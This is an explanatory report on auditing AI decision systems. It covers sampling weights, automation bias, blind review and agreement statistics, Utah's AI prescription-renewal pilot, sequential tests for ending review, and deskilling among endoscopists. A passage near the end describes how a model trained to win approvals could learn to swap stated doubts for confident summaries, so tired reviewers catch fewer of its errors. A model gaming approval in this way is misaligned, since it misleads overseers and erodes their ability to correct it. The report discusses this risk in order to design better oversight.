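The weight of 100 is 1 divided by the claim's chance of selection, which was 1%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if people choose which cases to audit because they look doubtful, a simple average of the results can be wrong however many cases they audit. Weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this.

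The estimate is still uncertain, because another random 900 claims might have contained 6 errors or 13. Finding 9 is consistent with an expected number between roughly 4 and 17, or 400 to 1,700 errors among the 90,000 claims. The agency's total error rate is therefore probably between 4.5% and 5.8%. With a sample of 3,600, it would expect to find about 36 errors, and the range would narrow by about half, to between about 630 and 1,250.

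The agency can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling riskier claims more heavily. Suppose that 600 of the 900 confident errors are in the 15,000 claims with the next lowest confidence scores, and 300 are in the remaining 75,000. If officials review 350 claims from the smaller group and 550 from the larger, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,200 claims chosen evenly. Each reviewed claim then needs a weight of about 43 in the smaller group and 136 in the larger. Ao and colleagues used a similar approach to choose the best AI model for sorting customer support tickets. They picked the right model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human audits by about 90%.

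Many organisations check only the cases that software has flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines this practice in research where an AI reads records and marks who received a treatment. Checking the marked records shows how many the AI marked wrongly, but not how many treated people it missed. When people can't read everything, the paper recommends reading every record the AI marked as treated or unclear, every record where another field contradicts the AI, and a random sample of the rest. In the paper's example of a sample that is too small, a pilot of 400 records turned up only four missed cases, too few for the method to show which kind of error mattered more.

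### Labels influenced by the model

Random selection doesn't help if the reviewers copy the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how far an AI's suggestions change the labels people give. They used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five members of the public labelled each excerpt with themes from a list, such as mistrust of vaccines. A theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions first and others did not.

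The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when it worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when it had them, depending on how the screen displayed them. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its answers to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen them as text, although the answers were the same. The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the public. "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

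The suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them felt more confident. The participants were members of the public doing a task with several reasonable answers. Benefits officials applying written rules might resist such suggestions more, but experience may not be enough to protect them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

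At launch, officials at the invented agency review every claim but leave 2,000 of the model's 5,000 errors uncorrected. If the agency retrains the model on those approved decisions as though they were correct, the model learns to repeat the errors. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines a related process in which each round of training adds some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the previous model. In its experiments, retraining made models more accurate but also more biased, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

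The same influence can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. At launch the agency's officials override 4.9% of decisions, close to the true error rate of 5%. If automation bias lowered their catch rate to 30% and their wrong-override rate to 0.5%, as in the earlier example, they would override 2.0% of decisions even though the model's error rate hadn't changed. An agency that planned to end review once overrides became rare might end it because its reviewers had stopped reading carefully. The agreement rate that researchers sent to the developer in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* has a similar weakness, because the radiologists had already seen the AI's result when they agreed or disagreed with it.

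The remedy is blind review, in which an official decides some claims without seeing the model's answer. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for medical research, calls for researchers to state whether the people who set the correct answers had seen the AI's output. An agency can hide the model's answer on a random tenth of its escalated claims. If officials agree with the model much more often when they can see its answer, the agency knows their ordinary decisions are a poor test of the model.

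*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding an AI's output for randomly chosen patients, which would give a fair measure of accuracy but might deprive those patients of better care. A benefit office can avoid this problem by giving a second official a copy of the claim without the model's answer, while the claimant's case goes ahead as usual.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) combines random selection with blind review. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model refers the requests with the highest risk of fraud to staff, who decide whether to pay. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff also receive a random control group of requests. DWP does not tell them a request's risk rating or that the model referred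 it. DWP compared staff decisions on the two groups and found that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

Blind reviewers make mistakes too. In the earlier example of the invented agency, officials working alone were right on 90% of claims. An official who decided the 900 sampled claims without seeing the model's answers would disagree with the model on about 97. The model would be wrong in about 8 of those cases and the official in about 89. If the agency counted every disagreement as a model error, it would estimate the model's error rate on these claims at almost 11%, when the true rate is 1%. A panel has to settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model.

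### When reviewers disagree or make the same mistake

Simple agreement rates can make labels look more reliable than they are. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 of 100 pieces of work, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time. But each passes 90% of the work, so they would agree 82% of the time if they passed that share at random. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

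kappa = (actual agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Here kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Benefit decisions have the same problem if most claims are easy to approve. Two officials who approved every claim would always agree, even if neither had read any of them.

People disagree even when they have written rules. For *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), two of the three researchers used the same written criteria to choose which research papers to include. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and 0.28 on the full text of the papers that remained. They settled the differences by discussion.

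Disagreement among officials limits how accurate a model can appear. Suppose the rules are unclear on 2% of the invented agency's claims, and officials split evenly on those. A model that decided every clear claim correctly would still disagree with a single official on 1% of claims. Two years after launch, the agency could not tell from that official's labels whether its model was making errors or its rules were unclear.

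Having several officials decide each claim removes some random mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 99.1%. This greatly improves the records for training, but a majority of three would still be wrong on 2.8% of claims, so it could not by itself show whether a model's error rate had fallen to 1%.

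Adjudication can do better because the people settling the case look for more evidence instead of just voting. In medicine's formal version, a panel of experts reviews several sources of information, sometimes collected over years, to reach a best-estimate diagnosis. *The LEADING guideline* sets out what researchers should report about such panels, because existing guidelines did not fully cover their methods. At a benefit office, a panel could ask the claimant for a missing document or get a legal specialist to interpret an unclear rule. The panel's explanation could then guide both the officials and the model.

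Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the reviewers share. If every official wrongly counts back pay as income for the month when it arrives, they will all agree, and the model will learn the mistake. A test set labelled by the same officials will then count the model's wrong refusals as correct. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that checking an AI against human labels cannot correct errors in those labels.

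DWP's measure of fairness could have this problem. It compares how often the model flags requests from different groups with how often staff then refuse them, and it treats a refusal as proof that the model was right. In 2024–25 the model flagged people from some age groups more often than the comparison group, but staff refused a smaller share of those flagged requests. DWP decided to retrain the model. The check would not have found a prejudice that staff shared with the model. It also covers only flagged requests, so it can't measure fraud the model missed. DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past requests, so a shared prejudice could pass into the next version.

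*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that such biases are hard to find because, if one group gets more refusals, the records alone cannot show whether its claims are weaker or officials treat it worse. An agency can have outside experts examine some claims more closely, or compare the labels with a different measure of the same thing. It should also document who chose the labels, how people made them, and which ones are likely to be biased, as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends. That paper mentions the cost of a patient's care as an example of a proxy label, used to stand in for how much care the patient needs.

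Later events can expose a shared mistake, but only if the decision did not cause them. An employer's wage report is useful evidence because refusing a claim does not change what the employer paid. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example where the later event is useless as evidence. A model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. Doctors give a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get it and dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction. When developers retrain the model, it learns from more such deaths and predicts even lower survival for the next patient.

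### Facts that are missing from the model's file

An official may be right to override the model and still leave a misleading label. Suppose 100 claimants at the invented agency have an unexplained deposit in their bank account. The model refuses them all. An official phones their employers and learns that 30 of the deposits were back pay, so those claimants qualify. Unless the official records what the employers said, the model's training data will contain 100 files that look the same, 30 labelled "pay" and 70 labelled "refuse".

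The model cannot learn to tell these claims apart, however many labels the agency collects. It makes 30 errors if it refuses all 100 and 70 if it approves them all. Retraining could make the model worse if officials phone employers only when something about a claim seems odd. The model might then learn that claims with deposits usually deserve approval, when this is true only of the ones that made an official suspicious.

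When officials override the model, they should therefore record any fact from outside the file that they relied on. If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the agency can give it to the model, for example by adding employers' wage reports to every claim, or keep escalating those claims. This limits the case for temporary review, because training the model on officials' decisions does not replace them when they correct it by finding out things it can't.

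### The cost of a random, blind audit

People who want review to be temporary need a random, blind audit as much as anyone else, because they have to show that the model is good enough to work without review, and ordinary review records cannot show this.

At the invented agency, the audit would take much less work than reviewing every claim, which takes about nine officials. One official deciding 50 claims a day would need 18 days to decide 900 ordinary claims blind. If a panel of three settles the 97 disagreements, and each member spends three times as long on a claim as an official normally would, that adds about 18 days of work. The panel should also check some claims on which the official and the model agreed, because the two will occasionally make the same mistake.

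The panel could also settle just a random 900 of the escalated claims to estimate the number of errors among all 10,000 to within about 320 either way. These claims take longer and produce far more disagreements, so this part would need about 120 days. The whole audit would take about 160 working days, or roughly three quarters of one official's year.

Officials who only reread the file will miss errors that depend on facts outside it. The United States pays for a more thorough check of unemployment benefits. Each state draws a random sample of payments and denials every week, and trained investigators check the facts with claimants, employers and others, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Most states examine at least 480 payments and 450 denials a year, a total close to the invented agency's sample. If each investigation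 took half a day, 900 would occupy two officials for a year.

Even these investigators find it harder to learn about people the state refused. In the 2024 figures, they completed about 98% of both payment and denial cases, often using sources other than the claimant. But they did not interview the claimant in 19% of payment cases and 41% to 56% of denial cases, depending on the type of denial.

The audit takes longer as the model improves. Two years after launch, the invented agency's model makes 1,000 errors. If 82% of them are still in the escalated claims, the other 90,000 claims contain 180. A random sample of 900 of those claims would contain about two errors, and finding two would be consistent with anything from about 25 to 720 errors among the 90,000. To find nine errors again, the agency would have to sample 4,500 claims, and this part of the audit would take about 170 days instead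 of 36.

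## Withdrawing review in stages: Utah's prescription renewals and the evidence needed

Utah is trying out a plan to withdraw human review in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions online through an AI chatbot made by Doctronic. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) explains that state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive laws for companies with promising technology. At first, doctors check every renewal. Later they are to check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and finally they are to check only a sample.

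### The three phases

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew. It can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

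| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase 2, a patient could already be taking the wrong medicine when a physician spots the mistake. In phase 3, physicians would also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

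A case can also reach a physician in other ways. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a Doctronic physician. The system must escalate a case when it is complex or the information conflicts, for example if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose.

Medical Economics (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both reported that in the first phase, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed agreement, however, sets the figure at 250 patients in total, whatever they take. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 patients in each would mean at least 2,250. In the second phase, review covers every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

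The agreement requires Doctronic to measure several things, including how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and, from phase 2, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. It sets no pass mark for any of these. Utah set pass marks for another company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

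### The first nine months

About three months after the launch, the state reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the risk in each case where a physician disagreed with the AI, and no rating was higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

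In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, or 97% including cases where a second physician agreed with the AI after the first disagreed. Physicians also judged 31% of the escalations too cautious, and Doctronic said it could tune the system to escalate less. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state had started an independent review.

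The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained the data Doctronic had sent to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the results for the state.

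Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the May results. The two figures probably measure different things, because a request can fail before the AI makes any recommendation, for instance if it can't match the patient's name to the label.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, wanted the pilot suspended. Its members had learned of the pilot only after it went live. In a letter of April 20, 11 of the 14 members argued that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board said it supported exploring AI but wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals first.

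The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also said that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in phase 1 before phase 2 begins, so reaching 250 patients is not enough. But the state's main reason for letting the pilot continue was that physicians were reviewing every renewal, and that reason no longer applies once phase 1 ends.

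According to Perrone, doctors were still reviewing every refill order in July, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October, but it allows one extension of up to a year. The service was still available in November.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians check n renewals and find no serious error. The true rate of serious errors, p, may still be above zero, because the AI may simply not have met the cases it gets wrong. If each renewal carries the same risk, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the solution of:

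(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is often called the rule of three.

| Renewals without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A first phase without errors would therefore prove very little about rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in one of every thousand renewals, it would still have a 78% chance of completing 250 without one. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would harm or endanger about 100 people annually.

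The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace collecting 30,000 would take more than 37 years. A single serious error would extend the wait, because the highest plausible rate of serious errors is about 4.7/n after one error in n renewals, compared with 3/n after none.

The 3/n rule also assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they caught only 60%, like the reviewers in the invented benefit agency, the limit when no serious errors were found would be 5/n, or 2% after 250 renewals. The 3/n rule doesn't apply if any of Utah's 13 renewals with safety concerns was a serious error, and some may have been. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they made up more than 2% of the total.

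Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events, but this is weak evidence that the AI is safe. In phase 1, a physician who rejects a dangerous renewal prevents the harm, so a low number of injuries may be due to the physicians' review. The state needs to know what would have happened if the rejected renewals had gone through.

### Riskier drugs

The first 250 patients have to represent a very varied group. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of drugs in the pilot at 192, or little more than one patient per drug on average. The drugs range from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. If 10 of the 250 patients took blood thinners and the AI made no serious error with any of them, its error rate on blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. (This figure comes from the full equation because 3/n is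 too rough for so few cases.) The press reported a review of 250 patients in each class, which would have been a much better test.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed separate rules for some drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, from the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and anyone who gave a worrying answer would be sent to a physician. They would also have to see a physician after about 90 days, then have a physician's review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. People taking prednisone long term would see a physician after 60 days and every quarter after that.

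For these drugs, the proposal would in effect make human review permanent, but through regular appointments instead of a check on every renewal. The AI could still handle the refills in between. This seems better than applying the same three phases to every drug, because a hundred correct renewals of vitamin D don't show whether the AI can recognise the signs of internal bleeding.

Phase 3 has a similar difficulty with small numbers. At the pace of the first nine months, the AI would complete fewer than 800 renewals a year, and a 10% sample would contain fewer than 80. Even if physicians found no errors in a year's sample, the rate of serious errors could still be almost 4%. Automation should increase the number of renewals, and a 5% sample of 10,000 a month would be plenty to detect common errors. Until then, the state would learn more by requiring a fixed number of checks each month, sampling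 high-risk drugs more heavily, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Why agreement with physicians is a weak test

Doctronic's headline results are concordance rates, which measure how often physicians agreed with the AI, not how often it was right. A 91% rate doesn't require good judgment, since a program that approved every request unread would score the same if physicians would approve 91% of them. The rate also covers only cases the AI judged safe to renew, because it had already sent a physician the ones it considered unsuitable. Physicians still disagreed with about one in eleven of the remaining decisions.

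The figure rose from 91% to 97% because a second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disagreements, not because the AI performed better. Under the state's description of phase 1, only disagreements get this second review. If the first physician wrongly agrees with the AI, nobody checks the case again, and the error counts as a success. To treat agreements and disagreements alike, the second physician would also have to review a random sample of the agreements, and do it blind.

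A concordance rate also counts all mistakes equally. One system might disagree with physicians on 25 renewals out of 250 because the physicians would have renewed for 90 days instead of 60. Another might disagree on only one, because it renewed a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding internally. The second system is more dangerous, even though its concordance rate is higher, at 99.6%. Doctronic's risk ratings help, but they cover only the cases where somebody disagreed.

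Physicians and the AI can also agree because they lack the same information. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that a recent blood test found the patient's kidneys are failing. A physician who reads the same file will probably approve the renewal too. Nonalgorithmic quotes a similar warning about escalation from an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which says that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

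State officials considered requiring Doctronic to get patients' medical records. They recommended instead that it encourage patients, on the first or second visit, to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any declined. Officials feared that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. They also argued that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is hard to accept, because the same memo proposes laboratory tests for patients on blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and the list also includes metformin, another drug that needs monitoring.

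Tuning the system to escalate less would weaken the existing evidence further, because the results from the first five months come from the more cautious system. If the AI renewed all the cases it had escalated too cautiously, it would handle about 81% of cases instead of 72%, but it would probably also renew some that need a physician. After the change, the count of error-free renewals should restart from zero, at least for the kinds of cases the change affects.

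### How often doctors get it wrong

Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how often doctors make the same mistake. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics assume. Doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of requests with only a brief look at recent tests. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. Officials concluded that requiring full records from Doctronic would hold it to a standard several conventional services don't meet.

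Officials acknowledged that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist or emergency doctor usually sees the patient, and past test results matter most in long-term illness, the pilot's focus. Officials also had little national data on how thoroughly doctors check renewals. Without a measured human error rate, nobody can say whether Doctronic's AI is safer than the service it would replace.

Utah could measure both by sending the same random set of requests to the AI and to doctors working as they normally do. A panel with access to full medical records would then judge the decisions without knowing who had made them. If doctors made serious errors in 1% of renewals and the AI in 2%, a study would need about 2,300 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating the two groups as separate samples. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 from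 each. Officials might have to accept a looser conclusion, such as that the AI is unlikely to make serious errors more than three times as often as doctors.

Some patients would otherwise get no renewal, and the comparison should include them. The memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. If quick refills keep more people on treatment, an AI could save lives even if it makes slightly more errors than a doctor. Utah hasn't yet shown that its service does this, but it could find out by tracking whether patients who use the service go without their medicine less often than similar patients who don't.

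### Eye screening without a doctor

Screening for diabetic eye disease already works without a doctor checking each result. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an AI that examines photographs of the retina and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in a year. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that made it, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

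The researchers set the pass marks before the trial. The AI had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. A separate centre of expert graders decided who had the disease, using more detailed images than the AI received, so the AI could not score well just because a reviewer agreed with it.

The trial had fewer patients than Utah's first two phases combined, but it provided better evidence on its question. About 200 of the participants had the disease, enough to measure how often the AI missed it. The AI missed about one case in eight. Regulators could still judge that acceptable for a screening test, because many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and those with a clear result should come back within a year, when a missed case could be found. A missed drug interaction may harm the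 patient before anyone has another chance to catch it.

### Rules for ending review and bringing it back

Before phase 1 ends, Utah could state in writing the highest rate of serious errors it will accept, how many cases it needs and who decides what counts as an error. Perrone reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Setting the acceptable error rate in advance would be a first step towards such standards, especially if the state chose the cases and paid independent physicians to judge them.

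The pass mark also has to account for luck. Legion's mark of more than 98% on 250 requests permits at most four disagreements. A system whose recommendations physicians reject 3% of the time in the long run would pass about 13% of the time. If its maker could keep submitting new batches of 250, the system would have roughly an even chance of passing within five batches. Legion's second stage is much harder to pass by luck. A system that physicians disagree with 2% of the time would pass it only about once in 200 attempts.

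A sequential test lets people who run a pilot check the results as they arrive without giving a weak system repeated chances to pass. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. It compares two error rates, one low enough to end review and one too high, and keeps a running score of which fits the results better.

The invented benefit agency could use such a test two years after launch. It would compare its hoped-for error rate of 1% with 3.2%, the rate at which reviewing every claim begins to reduce errors. Officials investigate randomly chosen claims one at a time. An error is 3.2 times as likely at the higher rate, while a correct decision is only about 2% less likely. The test adds the logarithms of these ratios:

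- an error adds ln(0.032 / 0.01) = 1.163
- a correct decision adds ln(0.968 / 0.99) = −0.0225

If both are divided by 0.0225, each error adds 52 points to the score and each correct decision subtracts 1. The agency ends review if the score falls to −131 and keeps it if the score reaches 131. These limits are ±ln(0.95 / 0.05) divided by 0.0225, and they keep the chance of a wrong conclusion to about 5% in either direction.

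A run of 131 correct decisions would be enough to end review, and each error would require another 52. Three errors among the first 27 claims would be enough to keep review in place. If the true error rate is 1%, the test takes about 250 claims on average. An equally reliable test with a fixed number of claims would need about 420.

The agency can use almost the same score to decide when to restore review. The score restarts at zero when review ends, and from then on it can't drop below zero. Otherwise a year of good results could build up a large negative score and hide a sudden drop in accuracy caused by drift. Review returns when the score reaches 131. If the invented agency audits 75 random claims a month and its error rate jumps from 1% to 3.2%, review will return after about 160 claims on average, or roughly two months. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm will restore review about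 once every two and a half years.

A score like this works for errors that happen fairly often. Serious prescribing errors should be rare, and waiting for several of them before acting would be indefensible. Utah could bring back prior review of a drug after one confirmed serious error and keep it in place until someone finds the cause. It could also bring back prior review when pharmacists refer unusually many renewals to physicians, when Doctronic changes the model, or when a monthly audit doesn't arrive.

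The state can already do this. It can change the pilot's safeguards, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But the agreement doesn't specify any error rate or event that would require the state to act, so officials would have to decide whether to act after patients had come to rely on one-minute refills and the company had built its business on them.

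## What is lost when review ends: warning of change, human skill and a way back

Suppose the invented benefit agency stops reviewing every claim two years after launch, when its model is wrong on 1% of them. Its error rate falls, because by then officials were adding more errors than they removed. But review also meant that officials could notice if the model got worse, that the agency kept staff who knew the rules, and that it could still decide claims if it stopped using the model. The error rate doesn't measure these benefits, so an agency can lose them without noticing.

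### How quickly an audit detects a change

Suppose a new law counts rent from a lodger as income, but the model still leaves that rent out. The agency could monitor the model's average confidence score and approval rate without anyone checking a decision, but both would look normal. In a recession, the agency could see many unfamiliar claims and a sharp change in the approval rate even though the model was still accurate. To know whether accuracy has fallen, someone has to work out the right answer to some recent claims.

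An audit sample provides those answers. Suppose the invented agency uses a simpler rule than the running score described earlier and raises an alarm when a month's sample contains unusually many errors. The thresholds below would cause a false alarm in about one month out of 50 if the true error rate stayed at 1%.

| Claims audited each month | Errors that raise the alarm | Average wait if the error rate doubles to 2% | Average wait if it triples to 3% | Extra wrong decisions by then, if it triples |
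|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 11 months | 6 months | 970 |
| 100 | 4 | 7 months | 3 months | 470 |
| 400 | 9 | 2.5 months | 1.2 months | 200 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 1.1 months | 1 month | 170 |

If the error rate tripled, auditing a sample of 400 claims a month instead of 25 would prevent about 770 wrong decisions. A sample of 1,600 would prevent only about 30 more. Auditing 400 a month, with a panel to settle disagreements, would take a little less than one official's working year.

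Full review would also give managers warning of a rise in the model's errors. If the error rate tripled, officials who kept their usual catch rate and wrong-override rate would make about 312 overrides a month instead of 215, and managers could spot that within weeks. But full review takes nine officials, and the agency would still have to check whether the model or the officials had changed.

Random audits are poor at finding errors confined to a small group of claims. If the lodger rule affects 200 claims a year and the model gets them all wrong, the overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, and even the audit of 400 claims a month could miss the increase for years. Checking 20 claims from people with lodgers would reveal the problem in a day. The agency should therefore audit the affected claims separately whenever a rule, an application form or the model changes.

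### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

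In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference could be chance, but it is a reason to suspect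 that the mix of patients changed. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not fall.

If the loss of skill is real, it also affects trials of AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials compare examinations done with AI to examinations done without it, often by the same doctors. If using AI makes those doctors worse when they work without it, the trial will exaggerate the AI's benefit.

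The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers measured how often 13 endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, over 5,013 examinations done before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
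|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have paid less attention because they were still using AI on other days, and that this effect disappears once the AI is removed. But the experienced Norwegians did no better with the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

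Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although ordinary improvement over those years may have hidden some loss of skill. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is therefore weak. But all these doctors still examined patients themselves, so the studies can't show what happens to benefits officials who have not decided a claim for three years.

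### Approving decisions instead of making them

Mitchell and colleagues' warning that oversight skills fade with long use of AI builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about automation in general in 1983. She argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues say AI agents make this worse because they produce long plans and records faster than anyone can read them, so people start to approve whatever reads well.

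Training could unintentionally reinforce the problem if developers treat approvals as a sign of success. Suppose the invented agency's model can explain a refusal by listing its doubts or by giving a short, confident summary. Tired officials approve 50 out of 100 wrong refusals when they see the doubts, and 80 when they see the summary. If the model is trained to increase approvals, it learns to write summaries. Officials then catch fewer of its errors, their approvals go back into training, and the approval rate rises even though the decisions are no better.

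Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. They cite evidence for some of its parts, such as people's preference for chatbots that agree with them, but much of the evidence on tired supervisors of agents is self-reported. In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people have to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is still unfolding. They answer the objection that training will make agents reliable enough to need no supervision by arguing that training on people's ratings works only if the ratings are good.

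This argument also counts against permanent review. An official who reads the model's answer 50 times a day practises approving decisions, which is a different skill from making them. Permanent review could keep officials in their jobs while they became less able to decide claims themselves.

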